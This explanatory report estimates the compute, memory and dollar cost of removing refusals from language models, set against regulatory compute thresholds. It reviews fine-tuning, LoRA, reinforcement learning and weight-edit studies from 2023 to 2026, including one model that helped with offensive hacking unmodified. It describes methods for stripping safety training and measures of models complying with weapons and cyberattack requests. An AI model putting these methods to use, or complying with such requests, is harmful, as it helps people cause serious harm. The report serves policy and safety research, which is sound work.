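# The compute cost of removing a language model's refusals, compared with regulatory compute thresholds

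## What is removed when a model stops refusing, and how is the cost counted?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Nearly everything it can do is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the program on a very large amount of writing. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most developers also train their models to decline harmful requests, but other people can train that behaviour out of an open-weight model. Refusal removal is any change to a model's weights that makes it stop declining such requests.

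Governments have begun to classify AI models by the compute used to make them. A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs oversight. A modification threshold is the amount of compute above which someone who changes another developer's model takes on legal duties. Whether either threshold could apply to refusal removal depends on how much compute the removal takes, which depends partly on how one counts it.

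### Refusal training, and why it comes off

The first stage of training usually uses the most compute. In it, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and so learns chemistry, programming, medicine and a good deal that could hurt people. Refusal training comes later. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes the common procedure, in which people or another AI model sort outputs into safe and unsafe, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then adjusts the weights to favour the safe ones.

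Training a model to refuse changes what it tends to write in response to a harmful request, but does not reliably delete what it learned before. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removes unsafe capabilities from a language model without damaging the model itself. Removing refusals therefore takes away a learned tendency to decline and leaves the underlying abilities roughly unchanged. Refusals are a pattern in the same weights as everything else, and whoever holds the weights can keep training them toward different behavior.

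A company that serves a model from its own machines can also filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these defences apply to a downloaded copy, and Lermen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a published model that later proves dangerous. They also cite work by Qi and others which found that training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

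### Fine-tuning, in whole or in part

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a fairly small set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which takes a lot of memory. The processor has to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight (the correction that the current examples suggest), and two running averages for each weight, which are kept by the usual optimiser (the routine that applies the corrections). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the effect of those averages at three times the memory of the weights alone. For a model of 65 billion parameters, Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, gives a total of more than 780 gigabytes, which is 12 bytes per parameter and about ten times what a leading data-centre processor of the time could hold.

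Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It is fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft for entirely ordinary purposes. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W, with k rows and n columns. During normal use the model multiplies its input x by W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path, so that the output becomes

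Wx + BAx

where B has k rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training touches only A and B.

W holds k × n numbers, while an add-on of rank r holds r × (k + n). With k and n both 4,096 and a rank of 16, W holds 16.8 million numbers and the add-on holds 131,072, or 0.78% as many. *LoRAFusion* (2025) gives 0.39% for the same dimensions, which is the size of only one of the add-on's two small matrices. The method rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to its weights. The original tests supported this well. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the matrices had a full rank as high as 12,288.

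Only the add-on needs gradients and running averages. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the weights. The saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRAFusion* reports a larger memory saving, nearly eightfold. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision saves still more memory, which let Lermen and colleagues work on a 70-billion-parameter model with a single processor.

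LoRA raised the training speed on GPT-3 from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per processor (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the same job took about a quarter less time. Volkov writes that LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters by three to four orders of magnitude "and, by extension, training cost", but the GPT-3 measurement suggests that computation falls far less than that. Every token still has to pass through all the frozen weights. Fine-tuning is quick mainly because it uses few examples. LoRA helps more by letting a job that once needed a cluster fit on one machine.

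Some removals skip training altogether. A weight edit without training is a direct change to the weights, calculated from running the model.

### Counting operations

Compute is counted here in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI systems, describes two ways to estimate the total for a training job. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents the same two methods as the options for applying the EU's AI Act.

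One way is to count the operations from the size of the model and of the data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these occur as the token goes forward through the model, when each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards from the error. For each layer, it calculates how the layer's input should have differed, which takes about two operations per parameter, and how each weight should change, which takes about two more.

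Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or one million tokens in all, takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass. Three passes take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

For the jobs that matter here, the factor of six is if anything too high. LoRA freezes most weights, and frozen weights need no correction, so the last two operations mostly drop out and the factor falls towards four. This fits fairly well with the quarter of the time that Hu and colleagues saved. A weight edit without training needs only the forward pass to collect its measurements, so its factor is about two. The parameter count can cause a larger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of their weights, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, counts only the active part. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion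 parameters but uses about 17 billion per token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = processors × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Studies usually give the first two terms together as GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for half an hour use four GPU-hours. The figure means little without knowing the type of processor, since a new chip performs far more operations in an hour than one from ten years ago.

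Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100%, because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs spread over many processors. For single processors, its guide reports 30 to 75% in its own experiments on image-recognition networks, and Epoch AI considers anything higher very unlikely. The guide also quotes a subjective estimate of 10% for people who make little effort to optimise, which may well be the right figure for an amateur running a short job on a rented processor.

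Suppose one processor with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (close to the rating of Nvidia's H100) runs for one hour at 30% utilisation. It performs 1 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, the 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP job in the earlier example would take 200 seconds.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method nearly always involves a guess about utilisation. If utilisation is the only guess and falls within the usual range, Epoch treats the estimate as accurate to within a factor of three. Some refusal-removal studies don't report enough to count operations directly. Volkov, for instance, reports minutes on a named processor and the number of examples but no token count, so the hardware method is the natural one. Setting utilisation to 100% in that method gives a ceiling that no real job can exceed, which for the processor above is 3.6 × 10¹⁸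 FLOP per hour.

### What a reported price includes

Studies of refusal removal tend to report the cost in dollars, but they don't all count the same expenses. They nearly always include processor rental for the final run. They vary in whether they include the cost of making or collecting the examples, running the attempts that fail, and testing whether the result works.

Lermen and colleagues' budget of under $200 covered rental and generating examples. They did not list testing in the budget, though they wrote a new set of questions for it and had a person read 886 answers. Volkov's figures, below $2.50 even for a 70-billion-parameter model, cover only processor time, and he could reuse sets of examples from the group's earlier work. His figures are therefore lower partly because they include less.

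The final training run can account for a small part of a project's total cost, even in a legitimate project. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained the Qwen model mentioned above for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final run cost under $450,000 in processor time. The whole project cost about $40 million, roughly ninety times as much, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. That ratio does not carry over to refusal removal, which aims at one narrow change and does not need a staff of three dozen. But there too, the price of the final run is a lower bound on what the first person to do it spent.

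The compute counted for removing a model's refusals may be far more than anyone after the first person needs. The removal produces a small add-on file, under 100 megabytes in Volkov's case, that anyone with a copy of the original model can attach without training anything.

Dollars also convert badly into FLOP. Volkov removed a smaller model's refusals in half an hour on a free cloud service, but the work still used compute. Processor-hours, given with the type of processor, are a better starting point. They still leave out some computation, such as what another model uses to write the examples, and they don't measure human labour, which has no FLOP value.

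### When a removal has worked

The standard measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Many studies report the complement, the attack success rate. A low refusal rate is necessary for a successful removal but far from sufficient. Volkov notes that the attack success rate counts attempts to reply, whatever their quality, so a model with a high score may be producing gibberish.

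A model that no longer refuses may still give useless answers, for at least two reasons. The change to the weights may have damaged the model in general, making all its answers worse. Researchers check for this by running ordinary ability tests before and after. Lermen and colleagues found no loss on two such tests; their 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 0.62 before. Or the model may be just as able but still answer harmful requests too vaguely or inaccurately to be of use. A multiple-choice exam will not reveal this. Someone who knows the subject has to read the harmful answers, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant. Volkov postponed measuring the quality of these answers to a later version of the paper, remarking that they looked reasonably good to the naked eye.

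Even the refusal rate is less reliable than it looks. The easiest way to measure it is to search answers for stock apologies, which misses refusals worded differently. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on this method, though on one of their two test sets they added a human reader and kept the higher count. Volkov found eleven different evaluations in the literature. Eight used their own question sets, and the judges ranged from people to phrase lists to other language models. A rate of 1% in one study and 5% in another may therefore not reflect a real difference.

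Removing a model's refusals also has a smaller effect when measured against what prompting alone can do. Unmodified Llama 2-Chat models refused almost every harmful request on one common test set, but a simple trick in the wording of the prompt cut the refusal rate to between 35 and 55%, with no change to the weights and no training compute.

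## What did the first studies spend, in 2023 and 2024?

In the autumn of 2023, four groups of researchers published five studies on training the refusals out of language models. Most worked on Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight family from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Meta had put a lot of work into those refusals. According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), it hired more than 350 people for just the first of three stages of safety training, and tested the models adversarially over several months. Four of the five studies give a price for at least one removal, and the highest is $245.

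### Ten examples, or a hundred

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples it takes to remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Then they gave it 330 new requests from eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of answers scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised that to 50.0%, on fifty to 80.3%, and on a hundred to 80.0%. The ten-example run updated the model's weights five times.

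The measure that plateaued at 80% reflects both the model's willingness to comply and the quality of its answers. A feeble attempt to comply could score a 3 or a 4 and not be counted, so the remaining 20% were not necessarily refusals.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. One training pass over Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of answers with the top harmfulness score from 0.3% to 16.1%.

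Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 examples and at most one GPU-hour per model. They repeated this on eight models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from five organisations, so the result was not specific to Meta's training. They trained all the weights, without LoRA, on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs. If a run used all eight, it took less than eight minutes.

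They tested refusals with 200 questions on crime, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had left out of the training examples. People checked the answers that an automatic filter let through. Gade and colleagues cite harmful-answer rates of 98.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model and 99.5% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between these rates and the 80% that Qi and colleagues got with the same number of examples.

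Preparing the hundred examples also took more work than one might expect. Yang and colleagues had other language models write more than 23,000 candidates, then picked a varied hundred and corrected those by hand.

### Two hundred dollars

The next two studies came from overlapping teams and used far more data. Gade and colleagues worked on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and spent under $200 at $1.50 per GPU-hour, or at most 133 GPU-hours. They did not publish the actual time. Volkov, who later reused their examples, puts their number at about 18,000 and calls them low-quality.

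On AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero with three attempts at each request. Gade and colleagues compared their cost with Meta's. The original training of the 13-billion-parameter model took 368,640 GPU-hours, or about $553,000 at the same rental price, at least 2,700 times the cost of removing the refusals.

They also checked the answers more carefully than most studies did. Three contractors, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged the answers to 783 further questions and disagreed on only 3% of them. The altered model complied with 99.5% of requests in most categories and with 90% of requests for hate speech. A single rater then scored how useful the answers were and rated them, on average, between moderately and very helpful.

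Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version using LoRA, one processor and a budget of under $200. Their model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench requests and 5 of the 783 questions, of which the original had refused 744. When they added 103 requests for copyrighted material, a subject absent from the training examples, the overall refusal rate was 1.9%. An earlier forum post with the same title as their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), credits most of the work on the method to one engineer.

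Both teams withheld their examples and exact methods to make the work harder to repeat. That was reasonable, but as a result neither paper gives the number of examples or the processor time used for a Llama model.

### Minutes on one processor

In mid-2024, Volkov, from the same circle of researchers, tried to reduce the cost of removing refusals from Meta's Llama 3. On one A100, the 8-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes and cost under $0.50, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Faster variants cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov describes the saving from newer methods as three- to fivefold, which fits the smaller model, but the larger model's time fell by only a third.

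He tested the models on HarmBench, a newer set of harmful requests sorted by subject. Excluding copyright, the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model complied with 0 to 23% of requests, depending on the subject, and the fine-tuned version complied with 86 to 97%. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 39% of cybercrime requests and 40% of misinformation requests. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 100% and 94%.

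Someone else removed Llama 3's refusals before Volkov did, publishing a good version of the 70-billion-parameter model 20 days after Meta released the original.

### A closed model, reached through a service

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did much the same to GPT-4 without access to its weights, which OpenAI keeps on its own machines. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of refusal training.) OpenAI was testing a service that fine-tuned GPT-4 on a customer's examples and gave the customer access to the resulting model. Zhan and colleagues submitted 340 examples. The original GPT-4 answered 4 of 59 harmful requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version answered 56 (94.9%). The four requests that the original model answered were borderline cases, such as tax advice and an advertisement for payday loans.

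They then estimated what an outsider would pay to repeat the work. Writing the harmful requests would cost $135, and generating answers and discarding the harmless ones would bring the cost of the data to $180. Fine-tuning would add $63, for a total of just under $245, with the data accounting for about three quarters. For the cheaper GPT-3.5, fine-tuning would cost $2.10, and the data would account for 99% of the total.

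The $63 is a rough estimate, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. Zhan and colleagues multiplied the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning price by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for ordinary use. (They print the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080 per thousand tokens, but their totals match only a price of $0.008.) The company also chooses what to charge for its service, so the price is a poor guide to how many operations its processors performed. This also applies to the cheapest result of the period. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20, after which 88.8% of its answers got the top score for harm.

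A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can read the examples, refuse the job, or add examples of its own. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into 100 harmful ones, the share of answers given the top harmfulness score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Screening worked less well, as OpenAI's checks stopped none of the Qi team's training sets. The company began to block some harmful inputs after hearing from Zhan and colleagues, but their 340 examples still got through.

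In the table, "not reported" means the researchers published no figure, and a dash means they may or may not have published one. Several studies measured harmful answers instead of refusals, and the two measures are not interchangeable.

| Study and model | Examples | GPU time | Cost | Refusals or harmful answers, before → after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10; 100 | – | – | Answers with top harm score: 0.3% → 50.0%; 80.0% | – |
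| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 | – | under $0.20 | Answers with top harm score: 1.8% → 88.8% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, eight models, 7B and 13B | 100 | up to 1 GPU-hour each | – | Harmful answers, Llama 2-Chat: – → 98.5% (7B), 99.5% (13B) | Helpfulness kept, by their account |
| Gade and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 13B | about 18,000 (from Volkov) | not reported; at most 133 GPU-hours at their price | under $200 | Refusals, AdvBench: 99.03% → 2.11% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
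| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 70B | about 5,000 (from Volkov) | not reported | under $200, with data | Refusals, 783 questions: 95% → 0.6% | MMLU 62 → 63 |
| Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4 (closed) | 340 | not reported | under $245, with data (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% → 94.9% | MMLU 82.0 → 81.3 |
| Volkov, Llama 3 8B | sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 | 5 minutes, one A100 | under $0.50 | Compliance by subject, HarmBench: 0–23% → 86–97% | MMLU 58.0 → 57.5; school maths 76.0 → 67.6 |
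| Volkov, Llama 3 70B | sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 | 45 minutes, one A100 | under $2.50 | Compliance by subject, HarmBench: 6–40% → 91–100% | MMLU 72.3 → 74.3; school maths 91.6 → 87.0 |

### Did the cost fall from hundreds of GPU-hours to minutes?

Volkov presents his result as the latest step in a decline in the compute needed to remove refusals, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He attributes the decline to better algorithms. Only the 2024 figure is a published measurement of refusal removal.

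The 2022 figure derives from the Alpaca project, which fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model in 24 GPU-hours. Volkov multiplied this by 65/7 to extrapolate to the 65-billion-parameter version, and got a little over 220 GPU-hours. The project actually dates from 2023, and it taught a raw model to follow instructions rather than removing refusals. Its training data would have worked poorly for removing refusals, judging by the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after training on the same data.

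Volkov picked the 65-billion-parameter model because it scores about the same as Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This comparison is fair for measuring how much compute it takes to unlock a given level of ability, but much of the reduction then comes from smaller models reaching the same ability rather than from changes in how people remove refusals. Comparing the original 24 GPU-hours for 7 billion parameters with 5 minutes for 8 billion gives a factor of about 290, while Volkov's comparison gives about 2,700.

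For the 2023 BadLlama work, Volkov gives a figure of "tens of GPU-hours" and cites private communication. The figure is compatible with the ceiling of 133 GPU-hours that follows from the published budget, but nobody outside the team can check it. It also isn't clear which run he means. He describes a LoRA run on the 13-billion-parameter model, while Gade and colleagues write that they didn't use LoRA. They are probably describing different models, since a footnote to the 2023 forum post lists two altered 13-billion-parameter models, one made with LoRA and one without.

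The bigger problem is that tens of GPU-hours is what one team used in 2023, not what removal required. That October, Yang and colleagues needed one GPU-hour on models of the same size, while training every weight. The obvious difference is that they used 100 examples and the other team used about 18,000, though Yang and colleagues went over theirs many times. Using fewer examples isn't an algorithmic improvement, and people could have done it in 2022 if they'd had an open-weight model that refused requests.

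Within one circle of researchers, removing a model's refusals went from taking under 133 GPU-hours on a 13-billion-parameter model to 45 minutes on one more than five times as large, in about eight months. Better software explains part of the change. Volkov credits improvements in how the processor handles memory and schedules work with an eightfold gain in speed. Better examples probably also helped, since he had the later set of about 5,000. He expected a further two- to tenfold reduction in 2025.

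### What the tests could not show

Searching for stock refusal phrases can misclassify responses in both directions. Yang and colleagues saw models open with a refusal and then answer anyway, which such a search would count as a refusal. Gade and colleagues saw models answer a milder request than the one made, without refusing, which it would count as compliance. Both teams used human readers to catch these cases.

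The baseline also differs between the two versions. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused 618 of the 783 questions in the forum post and 744 in the later paper, and Lermen and colleagues don't explain the change. This doesn't undermine the main finding, since the altered model refused 3 questions in one version and 5 in the other. But the 16-percentage-point change in the baseline is far larger than the differences between most of the refusal rates measured after modification, so ranking the studies by their last few refusals would be pointless.

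Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests were variations on how to build a bomb, and that none concerned biological weapons. A refusal rate near zero on this set therefore does not show how the model responds to the requests that worry governments most. When Zhan and colleagues tried 16 harder requests on their fine-tuned GPT-4, it refused 6 of them at first, and they needed several turns of conversation to get it to comply.

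Volkov's models complied with 96% of HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons. But for most subjects, HarmBench counts an attempt as compliance, even if it produces malicious code that does not run. The exception is copyright, where the model has to reproduce the protected text correctly. After fine-tuning, the copyright score fell from 27% to 17% on the small model and from 33% to 32% on the large one. Volkov points out that this test also depends on a model's size and abilities, so the result does not prove that the other answers were bad. But the copyright test was the only part of his evaluation that checked whether a harmful answer was correct.

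The tests of general ability have a similar gap. Most are multiple-choice, so a model can answer them without writing a coherent page. Volkov's only test of multi-step reasoning was a set of school maths problems, on which the small model's score dropped by 8 points and the large model's by 5. He calls the overall loss minimal, and some of the drop may be noise, because he used shortened tests whose scores vary by several points. But the maths score fell on both models, and it fell again when he used his faster fine-tuning method. This kind of damage would presumably hurt a harmful project with many steps more than a lost point on MMLU would.

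A refusal rate also doesn't distinguish a capable model from a weak one. With a small trick in the prompt, Lermen and colleagues' 7- and 70-billion-parameter models both refused no requests on AdvBench. Yet when the smaller model was asked for a plan by which an AI could kill everyone, the second of its ten steps was to develop a plan, which only restated the request.

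## What does removal cost on the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026?

The harm a model can do without refusals depends on its knowledge, and larger models have more of it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure willingness to comply and knowledge together. They removed the refusals from five Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, using the same 51 examples for each.

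### What the same 51 examples unlock

The quantity they wanted was a model's effective dangerous capability, meaning its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. Their safety gap is the difference in that capacity between a model as its developer released it and the same model without its refusals. Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers to check against. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such set, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They multiplied two substitutes instead:

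effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but they serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse got a score. The compliance rate is the share of replies that another language model judged compliant, across 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

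Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Compliance rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The exception was the original 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the others, much as Volkov had found with an earlier version. Accuracy multiplied by compliance stayed below 0.05 for most of the originals, whatever their size. If compliance reached 95% in both the smallest and largest altered models, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81.

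The formula probably understates how fast the gap grows. A model that knows nothing but answers every multiple-choice question would score 0.25 by guessing. Correcting for guesses lowers the smallest model's score to about 0.38 and the largest model's to about 0.76, so the score doubles from the smallest model to the largest instead of rising by a little over half.

The scores may also be too high overall. Dombrowski and colleagues had the models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, and the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The larger models lost less. WMDP did not detect this damage because it is multiple-choice, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than its WMDP score suggests. They also tested only two families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though the gap widened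 with size in both.

Larger models know more but also refuse more reliably, so a developer who tests only the release version would miss the trend. Open-weight models also keep improving. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the computational effort as relatively minimal for every model size. Their software can automatically search for training settings that work, so the compute used to get a result may include several runs.

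### A single request

A team at Microsoft (2026) made all 15 models it tested more compliant by training each on one fairly mild request, with no sample answer. The team used reinforcement learning, which developers often use to make models refuse, but rewarded compliance instead. The models had about 7 to 20 billion parameters and were based on the work of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, compliance increased in every category of harm in a standard test set, including many unrelated to the request.

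Microsoft's post doesn't report processor time or price. Training on one example instead of 51 does not necessarily cut compute 51-fold, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, and generating and scoring that text both take compute. A run with one example could easily take more FLOP than ordinary fine-tuning with a hundred. The method does save preparation, since nobody has to write or collect harmful answers. Data accounted for about three quarters of the $245 cost that Zhan and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in 2023.

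The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to compute. It was a reasonable guide when everybody fine-tuned on finished answers, because the number of examples then determined the length of the training text.

### Removal with no training

Removing refusals does not require training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, first reported that refusals in chat models depend largely on one pattern of internal activity, which a direct change to the weights can suppress. This edit uses no training compute, although calculating it and checking the result still take some FLOP.

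In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, editing the model, which needs no training compute, did less damage than fine-tuning. The edited models answered the trivia questions about as well as the originals, while the fine-tuned ones lost those 10 to 30 points. The trivia test was the only one that rated the quality of written answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different pattern for each, rather than a single pattern for all of them. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Suppressing these patterns left other components of refusal in place. An edited model may therefore still refuse some requests, and a claim that an edit has removed every refusal needs testing on more than one kind of refusal. Under a law that counts training compute, both partial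 and complete removal count as zero.

### Why memory may run out before FLOP do

Dombrowski and colleagues did not need more examples for larger models. If that holds generally, fine-tuning compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters that each token passes through. The table estimates the compute for one pass over 51 examples, assuming 500 tokens per example. It uses six operations per parameter per token, which is somewhat high for LoRA. The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter, the usual precision for this work, and processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100. They cover only the weights, and training needs additional memory.

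| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory for the weights | H100s to hold them | FLOP per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ |

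At 30% utilisation, one H100 could perform the operations for a pass through the 405-billion-parameter Llama in under four minutes, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the model. The FAR.AI team had eight H100s, which could hold about 300 billion parameters at two bytes each, and their software could not spread a job over several machines. To fine-tune the model, they wrote a separate program for a compressed copy of the weights. They could not apply the weight edit to that copy, so the method that needs no training compute failed on a model they could still fine-tune. The obstacle was software, and the researchers expected that better support for compressed weights would let their package handle more than a trillion parameters.

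The last row shows that a model can take less compute to fine-tune than another but need more memory. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K2.5*, lists 1 trillion parameters in total, with 32 billion in use for any one token. Fine-tuning it should take about a thirteenth of the compute per token of the largest Llama, so by FLOP alone it looks smaller than even Llama 3 70B. But its weights need about two and a half times the memory of the largest Llama's at the same precision.

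The successor, Kimi K3, is even larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The news site Forkast reports that the download is about 1.56 terabytes. That is just over half a byte per parameter, so the published weights are already compressed, but they would still fill the memory of twenty H100s.

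An individual could still afford removal. Renting four machines with eight H100s each, which together have more than enough memory to hold Kimi K2.5, would cost $96 an hour at $3 per processor-hour, twice the rate that Gade and colleagues used in 2023. Getting a job to run across four machines is probably harder than paying for them, and it takes skill that a small model does not require.

GPU-hours are also a worse guide to compute when most of the rented capacity serves to store the model. In that hour the 32 processors could perform at most 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while a hundred passes over the 51 examples would take about 5 × 10¹⁷, less than half a percent of that. An estimate from GPU-hours at the usual 30% utilisation would be about seventy times too high, so counting the operations directly matters a good deal for models of this size.

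Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service need to supply only the examples, because the service supplies the memory. The Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells access to running or fine-tuning language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for using the model, but these prices do not indicate what a service would charge to train it. A fine-tuning price would have to cover the idle memory and the seller's margin as well as the computation.

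Published figures for the compute needed to remove refusals from the largest model families of 2026, including Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4, are hard to find, though some may well exist. Forkast writes that minimal fine-tuning could strip K3's remaining safeguards, but it bases this on earlier research, not a test of K3. It also describes an evaluation in which the unmodified K3 helped with offensive hacking "without pushback", so K3 may have few refusals to remove for such requests. Moonshot has since introduced a successor, K3.1 Pro, but outsiders cannot modify it yet because the company has not published its weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot plans to publish them by 4 November.

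There is evidence that someone has removed the refusals from GLM-5.3. In September 2026 SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reported that a company had begun selling access to a version without safeguards, through a web browser or a programming interface. The report does not give the cost of making it. The company's customers only send requests to the model, so they need neither training compute nor the memory to hold it.

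### What reporters and toolmakers add

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a freely available program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, "without any specialist hardware", according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

The time is hard to compare with the researchers' figures because the article does not give the machine or the size of the model. The Llama 3.3 that Dombrowski and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The reporters may have used a compressed copy, a smaller version or a rented computer, and "specialist hardware" is ambiguous. The article also does not report refusal rates before or after the removal, or any test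 of whether the model got worse at other tasks.

The newspaper's test showed that a newsroom could remove a model's refusals using somebody else's software. The laboratory studies leave open whether non-specialists can do this, because Dombrowski, Volkov and the others are specialists, and ten minutes of a specialist's work may depend on years of practice. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal had once taken a more informed and persistent person, and was now much easier for the average person.

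Claims from people with something to sell or promote need more caution. The developer of the program that the Financial Times used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before, and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That time includes downloading and any failed attempts, so it doesn't measure processor time. He gave the newspaper no measurement of how well the altered Gemma 4 worked.

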